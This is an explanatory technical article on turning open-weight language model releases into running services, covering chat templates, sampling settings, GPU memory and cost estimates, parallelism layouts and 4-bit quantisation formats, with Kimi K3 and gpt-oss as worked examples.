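# From released weights to a reliable service: the engineering that open-weight AI models need

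## What a weight release contains and what a running service needs

A trained large language model is a huge collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that hold what the model learned from its training text. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means using a program to combine the weights with an input and produce a continuation of that input. Many developers keep the weights of their strongest models on private servers and sell access. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, credits Meta with helping to popularise such releases through Llama in 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek with drawing new attention to them through R1 in early 2025. OpenAI and Google now offer open-weight model families too, but reserve their most capable systems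 for services they control.

To run a downloaded model, a deployer has to load the weights onto suitable chips, put each user's message into the format used in training, decide how to pick words from the model's output, and send back the result. The developer made all of these choices before measuring the model, and the deployer may make them differently.

Open-weight releases also disclose less than open-source ones. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told Krywko that people often confuse the two. An open-source model should come with enough code and information for outsiders to study and modify the whole system, whereas an open-weight release can leave the training data and development history undisclosed. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. The chipmaker NVIDIA's page about the model lists the size of the training data,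 and how Moonshot collected and labelled it, as undisclosed. The G7 countries now ask people to state the degree of openness they mean instead of just saying "open". A deployer can run a model without its training data, so the missing information matters more for trust and research than for engineering.

### Owning, renting, and the closed alternative

The most direct way to use an open-weight model is to run it on one's own graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips. The operator then controls every setting, and no outside company sees the data. This can require a lot of hardware. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites the official deployment guide for Kimi K2, K3's predecessor, which gives 16 GPUs as the smallest unit on NVIDIA's H200 or H20 chips with 8-bit weights and room for 128,000 tokens of text.

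Many users therefore pay an inference provider, which hosts the model and sells access over an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. Many providers may offer the same model. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied the providers visible to AI Ping, a service that measures and routes such requests, in the last quarter of 2025. Of 29 listed providers, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1 and 23 offered DeepSeek-V3.1. The developer usually hosts the model too, but may not have spare capacity. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers.

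A closed model's API looks much the same to the customer, but its developer decides on the precision, prompt format and safeguards for everyone and can correct a mistake for all customers at once. When 23 companies host one open model, there may be 23 different implementations under the same name, and the developer is responsible for only one of them.

### What the download holds

Weight releases are fairly similar to one another. A copy of the Kimi K3 repository on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, contains 118 files totaling 1.56 terabytes.

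| Part | In Kimi K3 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 96 files, most of about 17 GB | The trained numbers |
| Configuration | config.json | Describes the network's shape, so that software can rebuild it around the weights |
| Tokenizer | tokenization_kimi.py and its settings | Splits text into tokens, often words or parts of words, and numbers them |
| Prompt format | encoding_k3.py | Turns a list of messages and tools into one sequence |
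| Generation settings | generation_config.json | Suggests defaults for producing text |
| Licence | LICENSE | Sets the terms of use |
| Model card | README.md | Describes the model, its scores and its intended use |

Weights make up nearly all the bytes in a release, but the model's behavior also depends a good deal on the small files. The prompt format usually comes as a chat template, a short file written in the templating language Jinja. Kimi K2.6, an earlier release on Hugging Face, has a 112-line template, but Kimi K3 came without one. A contributor to Moonshot AI's repository pointed out that K3's format existed only as Python code, which a server cannot use if it looks for a template and does not run the developer's code.

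The generation settings can be even sparser. A Hugging Face copy of Kimi K2.5 has a 52-byte settings file, which gives a maximum length and the number of the token that ends an answer. Kimi K3's file is 53 bytes, too small to hold much advice on sampling. Moonshot lists the settings it used to evaluate the model in footnotes to the scores in the model card: the highest reasoning effort, a temperature of 1.0, and a top-p of 0.95 for single-step tasks or 1.0 for agentic tasks. A deployer who wants to repeat the evaluation has to find these settings there and enter them by hand.

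The Kimi K3 licence permits free use and modification, but a hosting business whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement for commercial use. Moonshot AI supplies the software and its output "as is", with no warranty that the model is fit for any purpose.

### What the developer keeps

A weight release may include only part of the software that runs the developer's API. One user of Moonshot AI's repository noticed that the official API lets a client write the start of an answer for the model to continue. The published formatting code doesn't support this, because it always starts a new answer.

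Input clean-up is another such layer. The published Kimi K3 code recognises messages from four kinds of sender: the user, the assistant, a tool and the "system", meaning whoever deploys the model. Many programs written for OpenAI's API now label the deployer's instructions "developer" instead. The contributor to Moonshot AI's repository found that the code skips messages with that label and raises no error. Unless the deployer renames the label first, the model will run without those instructions.

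Free software fills much of the gap. An inference engine, such as vLLM, SGLang or llama.cpp, loads the weights, schedules requests and offers an API in a familiar format, but it does not make the service safe to expose. According to vLLM's documentation, the option that requires a key from each client protects only some of the server's addresses, and at least one unprotected address gives the same access to the model. vLLM's request logging is also off by default, so the operator must switch it on to monitor individual requests.

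The same division applies to safeguards. In August 2025, OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, both trained to refuse harmful requests. But OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that some deployers will need extra safeguards to match the protections around the company's own API. OpenAI also cannot revoke access to the weights or add protections to copies that others already have. Along with the weights, the company published a guide to the prompt format and basic working versions of a browsing tool and a Python tool. Releases therefore differ in how much a deployer must rebuild.

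### One request through a running service

Suppose a company runs an open-weight model as an assistant, and a user asks whether the Moon or Mercury is larger. The user's program sends the server a list of messages, with the system prompt first and the question second. The system prompt contains the company's standing instructions, perhaps to answer in one sentence, so the company has already influenced the answer before the model starts running. The request also names a model, but the operator chooses which name the server responds to. Wu and colleagues therefore treat a model name in a hosted API as a claim that needs evidence.

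A language model continues a single sequence, so the chat template has to join the messages in a conversation and mark where each begins and who sent it. Two models fine-tuned from the same base can need different markers. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, compares two models fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. Mistral's own chat version puts the user's words between a pair of instruction markers, while Zephyr puts a speaker marker before every message. According to the guide, such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. The template also adds a final marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's question instead of answering it.

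Next the tokenizer replaces the text with whole numbers, each standing for an entry in a fixed vocabulary (201,088 entries for the gpt-oss models). The server checks that the prompt and the answer will fit into the context length, the largest number of tokens it will handle in one request. Operators can set this limit below the model's maximum to save memory, which is one reason two hosts of the same model may have different limits on document length.

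The engine now runs the whole prompt through the network, a phase called prefill. It stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Most large open models use a mixture of experts, in which the network contains many sub-networks and each token passes through only a few of them. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 sub-networks for each token, but all 896 have to be in storage because the next token may use different ones. The choice of hardware affects this stage, as does quantisation, which uses fewer bits per number to save memory but slightly alters the results of the arithmetic.

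Prefill ends with a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The engine converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token according to the sampling settings. Suppose the model gives "Mercury" a probability of 70%, "The" 20% and "It" 10%. Temperature divides the scores before the conversion. At 1.0 the probabilities stay the same, and at 0.5 they become about 91%, 7% and 2%. Top-p keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold, so at temperature 1.0, a top-p of 0.85 would exclude "It". If the client sends no settings, the server needs defaults. According to vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, the engine takes them from the developer's settings file if one exists, though the file supplies only the values the developer included.

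The engine appends the chosen token, computes a new set of scores, and repeats until the model produces the token that ends an answer or the text reaches a length limit. This phase is called decode. Because prefill and decode load the hardware differently, Li and colleagues measure speed by the time to the first token and the number of tokens per second after it. If the first token takes half a second and the rest arrive at 50 per second, a twelve-token reply about Mercury takes less than a second. Reasoning models first write out a chain of thought, which can be very long. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, gpt-oss-20b wrote more than 20,000 tokens per problem on average, which would take nearly seven minutes at the same speed. How the engine shares the chips among many users largely determines whether such speeds hold up under load.

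The model outputs a single stream of tokens, which a parser must separate into reasoning and answer. The parser must also recognise tool calls, which are structured requests for the surrounding software to run a function, such as a web search. The gpt-oss models label these parts as separate channels. In vLLM, the operator selects a parser to suit the model, and without a reasoning parser the server does not separate the reasoning from the answer. Users may then see the raw reasoning, which OpenAI advises developers to filter or summarise first because it may contain invented content and language outside the company's safety policies.

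After the server replies, the client must know what to send back with the user's next message. OpenAI wants the reasoning from earlier turns removed for gpt-oss, while Moonshot requires the client to return Kimi K3's reasoning in full, so client code written for one model will mishandle the other.

### The served model

Since so many choices lie between the weights and the reply, Wu and colleagues take the "served model instance" as the thing to test. They write what a host advertises as

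C = (m, v, q, φ, E)

where m is the model family and v the version, or checkpoint: one particular saved set of weights. The letter q stands for the numerical precision, φ for the decoding and serving settings, and E for the behaviour of the API, for instance the format of its tool calls. Two hosts can both truthfully advertise Kimi K2 and differ in any of the last four. Bad faith is not necessary for this. Wu and colleagues list an honest host with the right weights among their cases, because its engine, its tokenization or its low-level arithmetic may still depart from the developer's.

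Li and colleagues define a broader "service object", which adds price, speed, reliability and the time of measurement. Their definition suits a buyer choosing a provider. The five parts of C are enough for the narrower question of whether a model still behaves like the one its developer measured. With them, we can ask how much of a model's measured ability comes with its weights and how much each deployer must rebuild.

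A setting chosen by the deployer can greatly change how well the same weights perform. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME problems at three levels of reasoning effort, which the deployer sets in the system prompt. The model scored 50.4% at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 91.7% at high effort, well above the larger model at medium, though it has less than a fifth of the parameters. OpenAI designed the setting to trade accuracy against time and cost, so these results show how much it can change a score, but not how often deployers choose badly.

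Other parts, such as the agent software, seem to matter much less. Kimi K3 scored 67.5% on DeepSWE, a test of programming tasks, in Moonshot's own agent software, and 67.3% in a different program on the official leaderboard. On Moonshot's in-house programming test, it scored slightly higher in a competitor's agent software (73.7%) than in Moonshot's (72.9%).

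## Fitting the model into memory: hardware and its cost

Before an inference engine can answer a request, it must load the model's weights into memory that the chips can read quickly. A GPU comes with a fixed amount of this memory beside its processor, and the buyer can't add more later. The KV cache must fit in the same memory. Deployers can estimate the size of both from the model's configuration file before they rent or buy hardware.

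### Two formulas

The weights are the easy part:

weight memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 4 GB at 4 bits.

The cache depends on the network's shape and on how many people use it. A language model is a stack of layers, and in a standard design each layer lets a token draw on the tokens before it. For this the layer stores two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value, and it keeps a separate pair for each of several "key-value heads". The head size is the length of each list. So:

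cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens per user × users

Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model is dense, meaning that every token uses all of it, and has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads of size 128. With 2-byte numbers, each token adds 131,072 bytes to the cache, and a conversation of 32,000 tokens takes 4.2 GB. A graphics card with 24 GB has 8 GB left after loading the 16-bit weights, so it can hold only one such conversation. Ten such conversations at once would need 42 GB of cache, far more than the 16 GB of weights.

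The file size of gpt-oss-120b can be used to check the first formula. OpenAI reports that the model has 116.8 billion parameters. About 114.7 billion of them are in the expert layers and take 4.25 bits each, which comes to 60.9 GB. If the other 2.1 billion take 16 bits each, they add 4.2 GB, for a total of about 65 GB. OpenAI lists the checkpoint at 60.8 GiB, which is also about 65 GB (1 GiB is about 1.07 GB).

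The model therefore fits on one 80 GB GPU with about 15 GB to spare. Half of its 36 layers attend to only the last 128 tokens, so only the other 18 add much to the cache. At 2 bytes per number, the cache for a conversation of the maximum length, 131,072 tokens, takes 4.8 GB. Two of these fit comfortably, but a third would leave almost nothing for the engine's working memory.

### Kimi K3 on a single server

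The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. At 4 bits each, the weights would take 1.4 TB. A vendor gave that figure in a post on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, but another user pointed out that the files total 1.56 TB.

Two things account for the difference. The 4-bit format stores an extra scale factor for every 32 weights, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight, and Moonshot kept some of the network at higher precision. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a page of specifications and benchmarks, lists the attention layers and the shared experts (two per layer, used by every token) among those parts. The chipmaker AMD (2026) added up the file's 497,220 blocks of numbers and found 1,446 GB in the ordinary experts and 114 GB in everything else. By the first formula, these other parts hold only about 2% of the parameters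 but take up 7% of the bytes.

The error in the simple estimate is large enough to mislead a buyer. Eight of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, with 192 GB each, hold 1,536 GB. A 1.4 TB model would fit, but K3 is about 25 GB too large, even before any cache is added. Eight B300s, with 288 GB each, hold 2,304 GB and leave roughly 740 GB free. vLLM's launch guide, *Kimi K3 Is Here*, accordingly lists the minimum as eight B300s or 16 B200s.

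Not all of the 740 GB is usable. AMD's MI355X also has 288 GB of memory, and AMD calculated that each of eight GPUs would hold 205 GB of weights instead of the 195 GB from an even split, because its engine copies some of the smaller matrices onto every GPU. That leaves about 83 GB per GPU for the cache and working memory.

K3's designers made the cache much smaller. Only 24 of the 93 layers keep a cache that grows with the conversation, and each of these stores 576 compressed numbers per token instead of full keys and values. The other 69 layers keep a summary of fixed size. At one byte per number, a conversation of a million tokens takes about 14.5 GB on each GPU. If all 93 layers stored full keys and values for the model's 96 heads, the same conversation would need about 2.4 TB, more memory than the whole server has.

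The vendor also claimed in its post that a single eight-GPU machine would have no room left for a million-token cache. AMD's figures imply that the cache would fit, although AMD set the limit at 16,384 tokens in its own test run.

### Why every expert has to be loaded

K3 uses 104 billion active parameters per token, less than 4% of its total, so a token needs about as much arithmetic as it would in a dense model with 104 billion parameters. But all of K3's experts must be in memory, because each layer chooses which ones to use only when the token reaches it. K3 has over 82,000 experts across the 92 layers that have them, and a single token uses 1,472.

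A deployer could keep the experts in the computer's ordinary memory and fetch them on demand, but this would be slow. Each expert takes about 17.5 MB, and a single token needs 26 GB of them, which would take half a second to fetch over a connection that carries 50 GB a second. Serving more people at once doesn't help, since their conversations use different experts. If 200 conversations were in progress and their use of experts were spread evenly, each step would use about 97% of the experts in every layer.

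### Splitting a model across chips

When a model is too big for one GPU, the engine has to divide it, and there are several ways to do so.

Tensor parallelism cuts each weight matrix into slices and gives one to each GPU. The GPUs all work on the same token, then combine their partial results before the next layer can start. K3 needs at least 93 of these exchanges per token. To generate 100 tokens per second for one user, it has about a tenth of a millisecond for each layer, including the exchange, so the speed of the links between GPUs affects how fast it can respond. LMSYS, the group behind the SGLang engine, raised K3's speed for a single user from 44 to 113 tokens per second. Its *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) attributes 28 of the 68 tokens per second gained to faster exchanges between GPUs, more than to any other group of changes.

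Expert parallelism keeps each expert whole and spreads the experts over the GPUs. Each token's intermediate results are sent to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts, and the outputs are sent back. In K3, this means sending 16 copies of 3,584 numbers per token in each of 92 layers, and receiving the same amount back. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU or machine a run of consecutive layers. Much less data crosses between them, but a single request keeps only one of them busy at a time.

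The choice of layout can greatly affect speed. In *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control*, Yuan, Xi and Liu (2026) simulated four large MoE models, including K3, on 32 GPUs. Splitting every matrix 16 ways and the experts two ways took about four times as long as splitting the matrices two ways and the experts 16 ways. In the main set of runs, communication that the system could not overlap with computation took up at least about 90% of the time. Yuan and colleagues work for Inspur, which sells servers, and they simulated only the reading of a 4,096-token prompt, without a real engine or a queue of users. The ranking of layouts is probably more reliable than the percentages.

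Another drawback of tensor parallelism for K3 is that every GPU stores a full copy of the compressed cache, which has no separate heads to divide among them. LMSYS divided the cache by token position instead, which raised the capacity of eight GPUs from 1.5 million to 12.2 million tokens. When LMSYS replayed real coding-agent sessions with the copied cache, the GPUs ran out of cache space at 16 sessions and throughput collapsed. With the divided cache on the same hardware, throughput was still rising at 48 sessions. A deployer who has bought enough memory can therefore still waste most of it on duplicate copies of the cache.

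### Why Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends "supernode" configurations of 64 or more accelerators, all joined by fast links, for efficiency. The recommended minimum is eight times what vLLM requires.

A GPU works efficiently when it reads an expert's weights once and applies them to many tokens. On average, each K3 expert receives one token in 56, so a service needs nearly 1,800 tokens in each step to give every expert 32. While the model is writing answers, that means nearly 1,800 conversations at once, each with its own cache.

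Eight GPUs don't have enough memory for that many long conversations because each holds 181 GB of expert weights. Spreading the experts over 64 GPUs reduces that to 23 GB each. Even if every GPU also kept a full copy of the rest of the checkpoint, it would have about 150 GB left for conversations. Eight times as many GPUs would provide more than 14 times as much free memory.

According to vLLM, large-scale expert parallelism can slow each user's output because the network becomes the bottleneck, whereas tensor parallelism gives quick responses but serves fewer people. An operator with a few demanding users may reasonably prefer the small installation.

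### From loading to serving

Umans, a self-funded inference provider, put K3 online on the day Moonshot released the weights. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* reports that the first version ran on 16 B200s and passed its tool-calling tests within a day. It could process a prompt of over a million tokens, though the first word of the answer took two and a half minutes to appear. But it could safely handle only two agent sessions at a time. With four or eight, the cache filled up and work stopped.

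Umans then ran the model on the same kind of hardware with a different engine and layout, and had enough memory for about 150 sessions of 150,000 tokens each. Speed was now the limit, because in its benchmark the 16 GPUs never produced much more than 430 tokens a second in total, however Umans divided the model. If all 150 sessions were generating output at once, each would get fewer than three tokens a second.

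With 16 requests at a time, a single server with eight B300s produced 552 tokens a second, against 368 for the 16 B200s. This is one provider's test on its own workload, but a rival, Wafer, also measured about three times the output from eight B300s as from 16 B200s. The B300 cost only about 14% more to rent in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

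The cloud company Lambda also ran K3 on 16 B200s, split across two linked machines, and sent it 32 requests at a time. Each user received about nine tokens a second after an average wait of more than nine seconds, and for one request in a hundred the wait was 80 seconds or longer. Lambda capped the context at 49,152 tokens, less than 5% of what the model supports.

NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*, a deployment guide, sets a higher standard of 50 tokens a second per user on agent tasks with prompts of around 64,000 tokens. On 32 of its older H200s, NVIDIA could serve only four requests at once, at 40 tokens a second. Sixteen GB200s served seven requests at 56 tokens a second, and 16 GB300s served 24 at 58. These are B200- and B300-class GPUs paired with NVIDIA's own processors. Memory doesn't explain all of the jump from seven requests to 24, because only the GB300 set-up used a small helper model that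 drafts tokens for K3 to check. NVIDIA also assumed a typical acceptance rate for those drafts instead of measuring it.

### Smaller and older models

K3 is an extreme case. Most open-weight models need far less, as the table shows.

| Model | Total parameters | Weights | Smallest hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 14 GB | A computer with 16 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 65 GB | One 80 GB GPU |
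| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 151 GB at 4.25 bits | A 256 GB workstation |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 400 GB at 4.25 bits | A 748 GB workstation |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | About 1 TB at 8 bits | 16 H200s or H20s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 8 B300s or 16 B200s |

The two workstation rows are based only on the weight formula, with parameter counts from Yuan and colleagues, and do not estimate speed. At 8 bits, GLM-5.3 would take 753 GB, slightly more than the larger machine's 748 GB. That machine has a single B300-class GPU, which carries at most 288 GB, so most of its memory must be the processor's slower memory.

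K2 needs twice as many GPUs as K3 in the table, although it is a much smaller model. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and Moonshot's *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* specifies 16 GPUs. Eight H200s, with 141 GB each, would have only about 100 GB left after loading the weights. K3 needs just eight GPUs because each of its parameters takes about half the space and a B300 has twice the memory of an H200.

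### What the machines cost

In April 2026, a server with eight B300s cost about $550,000 in the United States, up from around $500,000 in late 2025, according to industry sources cited by Reuters (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026). This is roughly the minimum price of the hardware needed to run K3 oneself. The buyer also has to power and cool the server, and NVIDIA lists the power draw of its own version, the DGX B300, as 14 kW. Eight such servers, enough for Moonshot's recommended 64 accelerators, would have cost about $4.4 million at the April price, excluding the network to connect them.

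Fast links across a whole rack are expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* cites an estimate of up to $8.8 million for a rack with 72 of NVIDIA's next-generation GPUs.

The workstations in the table are much cheaper. The 748 GB machine went on sale in September 2026 for $91,000 to $93,000, according to TechRadar's *Supermicro just launched a $93,000 AI desktop*. TechRadar says this is seven times the price of a Mac Studio with 256 GB, which implies a price of about $13,000 for the Mac. Even two of the 748 GB machines together would have too little memory for K3.

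In China, where US export rules bar the sale of B300s, the same eight-GPU server already cost about $1 million in April. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that by late November sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price. That ratio implies a US price of about $570,000 to $680,000, somewhat higher than in April. The US price will probably rise further. NVIDIA's largest customers have heard that servers with its AI chips will cost over 15% more from early 2027, an increase that *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes to the price of memory.

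## Quantisation: storing and computing with fewer bits

Developers usually train models in BF16, a 16-bit format that most studies treat as full precision, but Kimi K3's expert weights take 4.25 bits each. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so quantising a model to 4 bits means rounding its weights to a small set of allowed values.

### Rounding to a grid with a shared scale

Weights differ greatly in size, so one fixed set of 16 values would suit few of them. A quantiser therefore takes a small block of weights, divides them all by a common scale, and rounds each result to the nearest value on a grid. It stores the scale and each weight's grid position, and the chip multiplies the value at that position by the scale to recover an approximate weight.

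K3 uses the MXFP4 format, whose grid is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, plus the negatives. Each block of 32 weights shares a scale, which must be a power of two. The standard rule for choosing the scale is to round the block's largest weight down to a power of two, then divide by four (Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues, 2026, *MXFP4 for LLM Inference*). If the largest weight is 2.4, the scale is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, and four weights from the block are quantised as follows.

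| Original weight | Divided by 0.5 | Nearest grid value | Multiplied by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.0 |
| -0.31 | -0.62 | -0.5 | -0.25 |
| 0.07 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.4 | 4.8 | 4 | 2.0 |

The 32 grid positions take 128 bits and the scale takes 8 more. That makes 136 bits for 32 weights, or 4.25 bits each.

The largest weight lost 0.4, more than the other three combined, because the grid is coarsest at the top. A largest weight of 3.9 would lose 0.9. It would also get a scale of 0.5, and dividing by that scale gives 7.8, but the grid stops at 6, so the weight would come back as 3.0. Frumkin and colleagues propose moving up to the next scale whenever the largest scaled value would reach 7, so that the weight of 3.9 comes back as 4.0. Their change beat the standard rule in 67% of the set-ups they tried, but raised accuracy by only 0.12 points on average.

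An unusually large weight, or outlier, makes the other weights in its block less accurate. Suppose one of the 32 weights is 24. The scale becomes 4, and the smallest non-zero magnitude the block can hold is 2. Weights with a magnitude below 1, including the 0.9, the -0.31 and the 0.07, round to zero, while the outlier is stored exactly.

NVIDIA's NVFP4 format limits this damage by using blocks of 16, so an outlier affects only 15 other weights. Its scale also doesn't have to be a power of two, and a scale of about 0.4 would recover the 2.4 almost unchanged. The smaller blocks increase storage to 4.5 bits per weight. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) notes that the largest of the 16 values in each block keeps nearly 8-bit precision.

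Another remedy is to mix the numbers in a block before rounding, using a step called a Hadamard rotation. For example, 24, 0, 0 and 0 become 12, 12, 12 and 12, which lowers the peak. The engine applies the same rotation to the inputs, so the product doesn't change. In Frumkin and colleagues' tests on six small models, rotation in blocks of 32 raised MXFP4's accuracy by 1.17 points on average but lowered NVFP4's by 0.45, probably because NVFP4's small blocks already deal with most outliers.

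### What to quantise, and in which format

The simplest choice is to quantise only the weights. The engine expands them to 16 bits just before using them and does the arithmetic at 16 bits. This method helps most when there are few users, because the chip then spends most of its time reading weights from memory. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) compares published measurements and reports that 4-bit weights made single requests 1.35 to 2.12 times as fast as with BF16 weights, but gave no gain with 256 requests at once. The result for 256 requests comes from one model and one source.

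To speed up the arithmetic as well, a deployer has to quantise the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. This is harder than quantising the weights because activations change with every prompt, and Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* that some are up to 100 times larger than average. The chip must also support the format. NVIDIA's A100 cannot compute in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, but the H100 can. The newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, can also multiply MXFP4 and NVFP4 numbers directly.

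The third candidate is the KV cache, which can take up more memory than the weights when many people hold long conversations. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, found that a 4-bit cache could lower accuracy by a point or less, but the loss depended heavily on the method. QuaRot, the cache method they recommend overall, cut a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, from 94.6% to 1.8%.

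K3 and similar models also keep a fixed-size summary in many layers, which can be quantised separately. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) stored each number in this summary in 8 bits instead of 32 in three smaller models. On the three tests of maths and science, the change in median answer length ranged from 2.7% shorter to 5.5% longer.

People who run models on laptops mostly use GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, which comes in many precision levels. The table lists the main formats for servers and two of the GGUF levels, with the bit counts that Kaya (2026) measured for those two in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*.

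| Format | Grid | Values per scale | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | Floating-point, finer near zero | Often a row or a whole matrix | About 8 |
| INT4 | 16 evenly spaced values | 32 to 128 | 4.5 in blocks of 64 |
| MXFP4 | Floating-point, finer near zero | 32 | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | Same as MXFP4 | 16 | 4.5 |
| GGUF Q8_0 | Evenly spaced | 32 | 8.5 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 4-bit, with some layers at higher precision | Mostly 32 | 5.0 |

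### Rounding a finished model

Most quantised models come from post-training quantisation, which rounds the weights after training. The crudest method rounds each weight to its nearest grid value. Better methods allow larger errors in some weights to keep the layer's output closer to the original.

GPTQ runs some sample text, called calibration data, through the model and records the inputs X to each layer. If W is the layer's original weights and Ŵ the rounded ones, it minimises

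‖XŴ − XW‖²

GPTQ rounds the weights in order and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the error so far. Suppose two weights are both 0.7, their inputs are always equal, and the allowed values are multiples of 0.5. Plain rounding turns both into 0.5, so they add up to 1.0 instead of 1.4. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.5 and adds the missing 0.2 to the second, which becomes 0.9 and rounds to 1.0, for a total of 1.5. The second weight is further from its original value, but the layer's output is more accurate.

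AWQ uses calibration data to find the inputs that tend to be largest, because errors in the weights they multiply do the most harm. It multiplies those weights by a factor s before rounding, then divides the inputs by s to compensate. It chooses s to minimise

‖(X ÷ s) Q(sW) − XW‖

where Q stands for rounding. With s = 2, a weight of 0.7 becomes 1.4, rounds to 1.5 and acts like 0.75. The error falls from 0.2 to 0.05, provided that the block's scale stays the same.

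Egiazarian and colleagues compared formats on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, quantising both weights and activations. The 16-bit model averaged 78.9% on four tests of knowledge, language and school mathematics. With plain rounding, FP8 scored 78.7%, NVFP4 74.7%, INT4 73.1% and MXFP4 69.3%. Their own version of GPTQ, which adds rotations, raised MXFP4 to 73.7% and NVFP4 to 75.8%. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats*, likewise found that MXFP4 lost a lot of accuracy, while the 8-bit MXFP8 lost almost none.

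Frumkin and colleagues disagree about the ranking. When they tuned the method separately for each format, MXFP4 did best on two of their six models and NVFP4 on the other four. They work for AMD, whose recent chips support MXFP4, while NVIDIA is arguing for its own format, NVFP4. Both groups' results suggest that buyers can't judge accuracy well from the format name alone, because the rounding method can matter as much as the format.

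Egiazarian and colleagues attribute about half of the loss to the activations. In Frumkin and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 79.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with MXFP4 for both weights and activations. With 6-bit activations and the same 4-bit weight format, it scored 85.7%, slightly above the 16-bit model's 85.4%.

The calibration text also affects how well a quantised model performs. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, quantised the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B to 3 bits with GPTQ. When they calibrated on Wikipedia text, the model averaged 28% on their tests. When they used its own worked solutions to maths problems instead, it averaged 65% and needed fewer than half as many tokens. Someone who downloads a model that a stranger quantised often doesn't know which calibration text was used.

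### Training a model for four bits

Quantisation-aware training simulates the rounding while the model is still learning. Each training step computes with rounded weights but updates a full-precision copy. If rounding one weight makes the answers worse, training can move that weight or adjust others to compensate. When training ends, the developer rounds the weights once more and publishes a model already trained to work at that precision.

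Moonshot did this for Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of K2, using INT4. *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this cut the files from 1 TB to 594 GB and roughly doubled output speed. For K3, Moonshot switched to MXFP4 weights and MXFP8 activations, and began simulating the rounding at supervised fine-tuning, the stage after pretraining when a model learns from example answers. MXFP4 does poorly when applied only after training, but K3 had much of its training to adapt to the rounding, and its 8-bit activations lose less precision than 4-bit ones would.

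Post-training methods cannot adapt a model this much. They are designed to preserve each layer's output on a small sample of text, and tiny errors can still add up over thousands of tokens. Lian and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-4B at 3 bits. The best post-training version scored 65% and used about 12,000 tokens per answer. Training with simulated rounding raised the score to 68% and cut the length to 9,500 tokens, while the 16-bit original scored 73% with 8,500. Egiazarian and colleagues found that training with simulated rounding consistently helped MXFP4 but did little for NVFP4, which had lost less accuracy.

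It matters to a deployer whether the developer or someone else did the rounding. A third party that rounds a 16-bit release to 4 bits produces weights that the developer never trained or tested. K3's published expert weights are already rounded to 4-bit values, so loading them as they are adds no rounding error. Expanding them to 16 bits neither harms nor recovers accuracy, but takes almost four times the memory.

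Converting MXFP4 weights to a different 4-bit format can introduce new errors. An evenly spaced grid would need 25 values to include every MXFP4 value from -6 to 6, but INT4 has only 16, so it cannot exactly represent a block that uses the full range. Moonshot's model card gives no scores for a 16-bit K3, so the effect of the original 4-bit choice on the model's quality is unknown.

### Why short tests miss some of the damage

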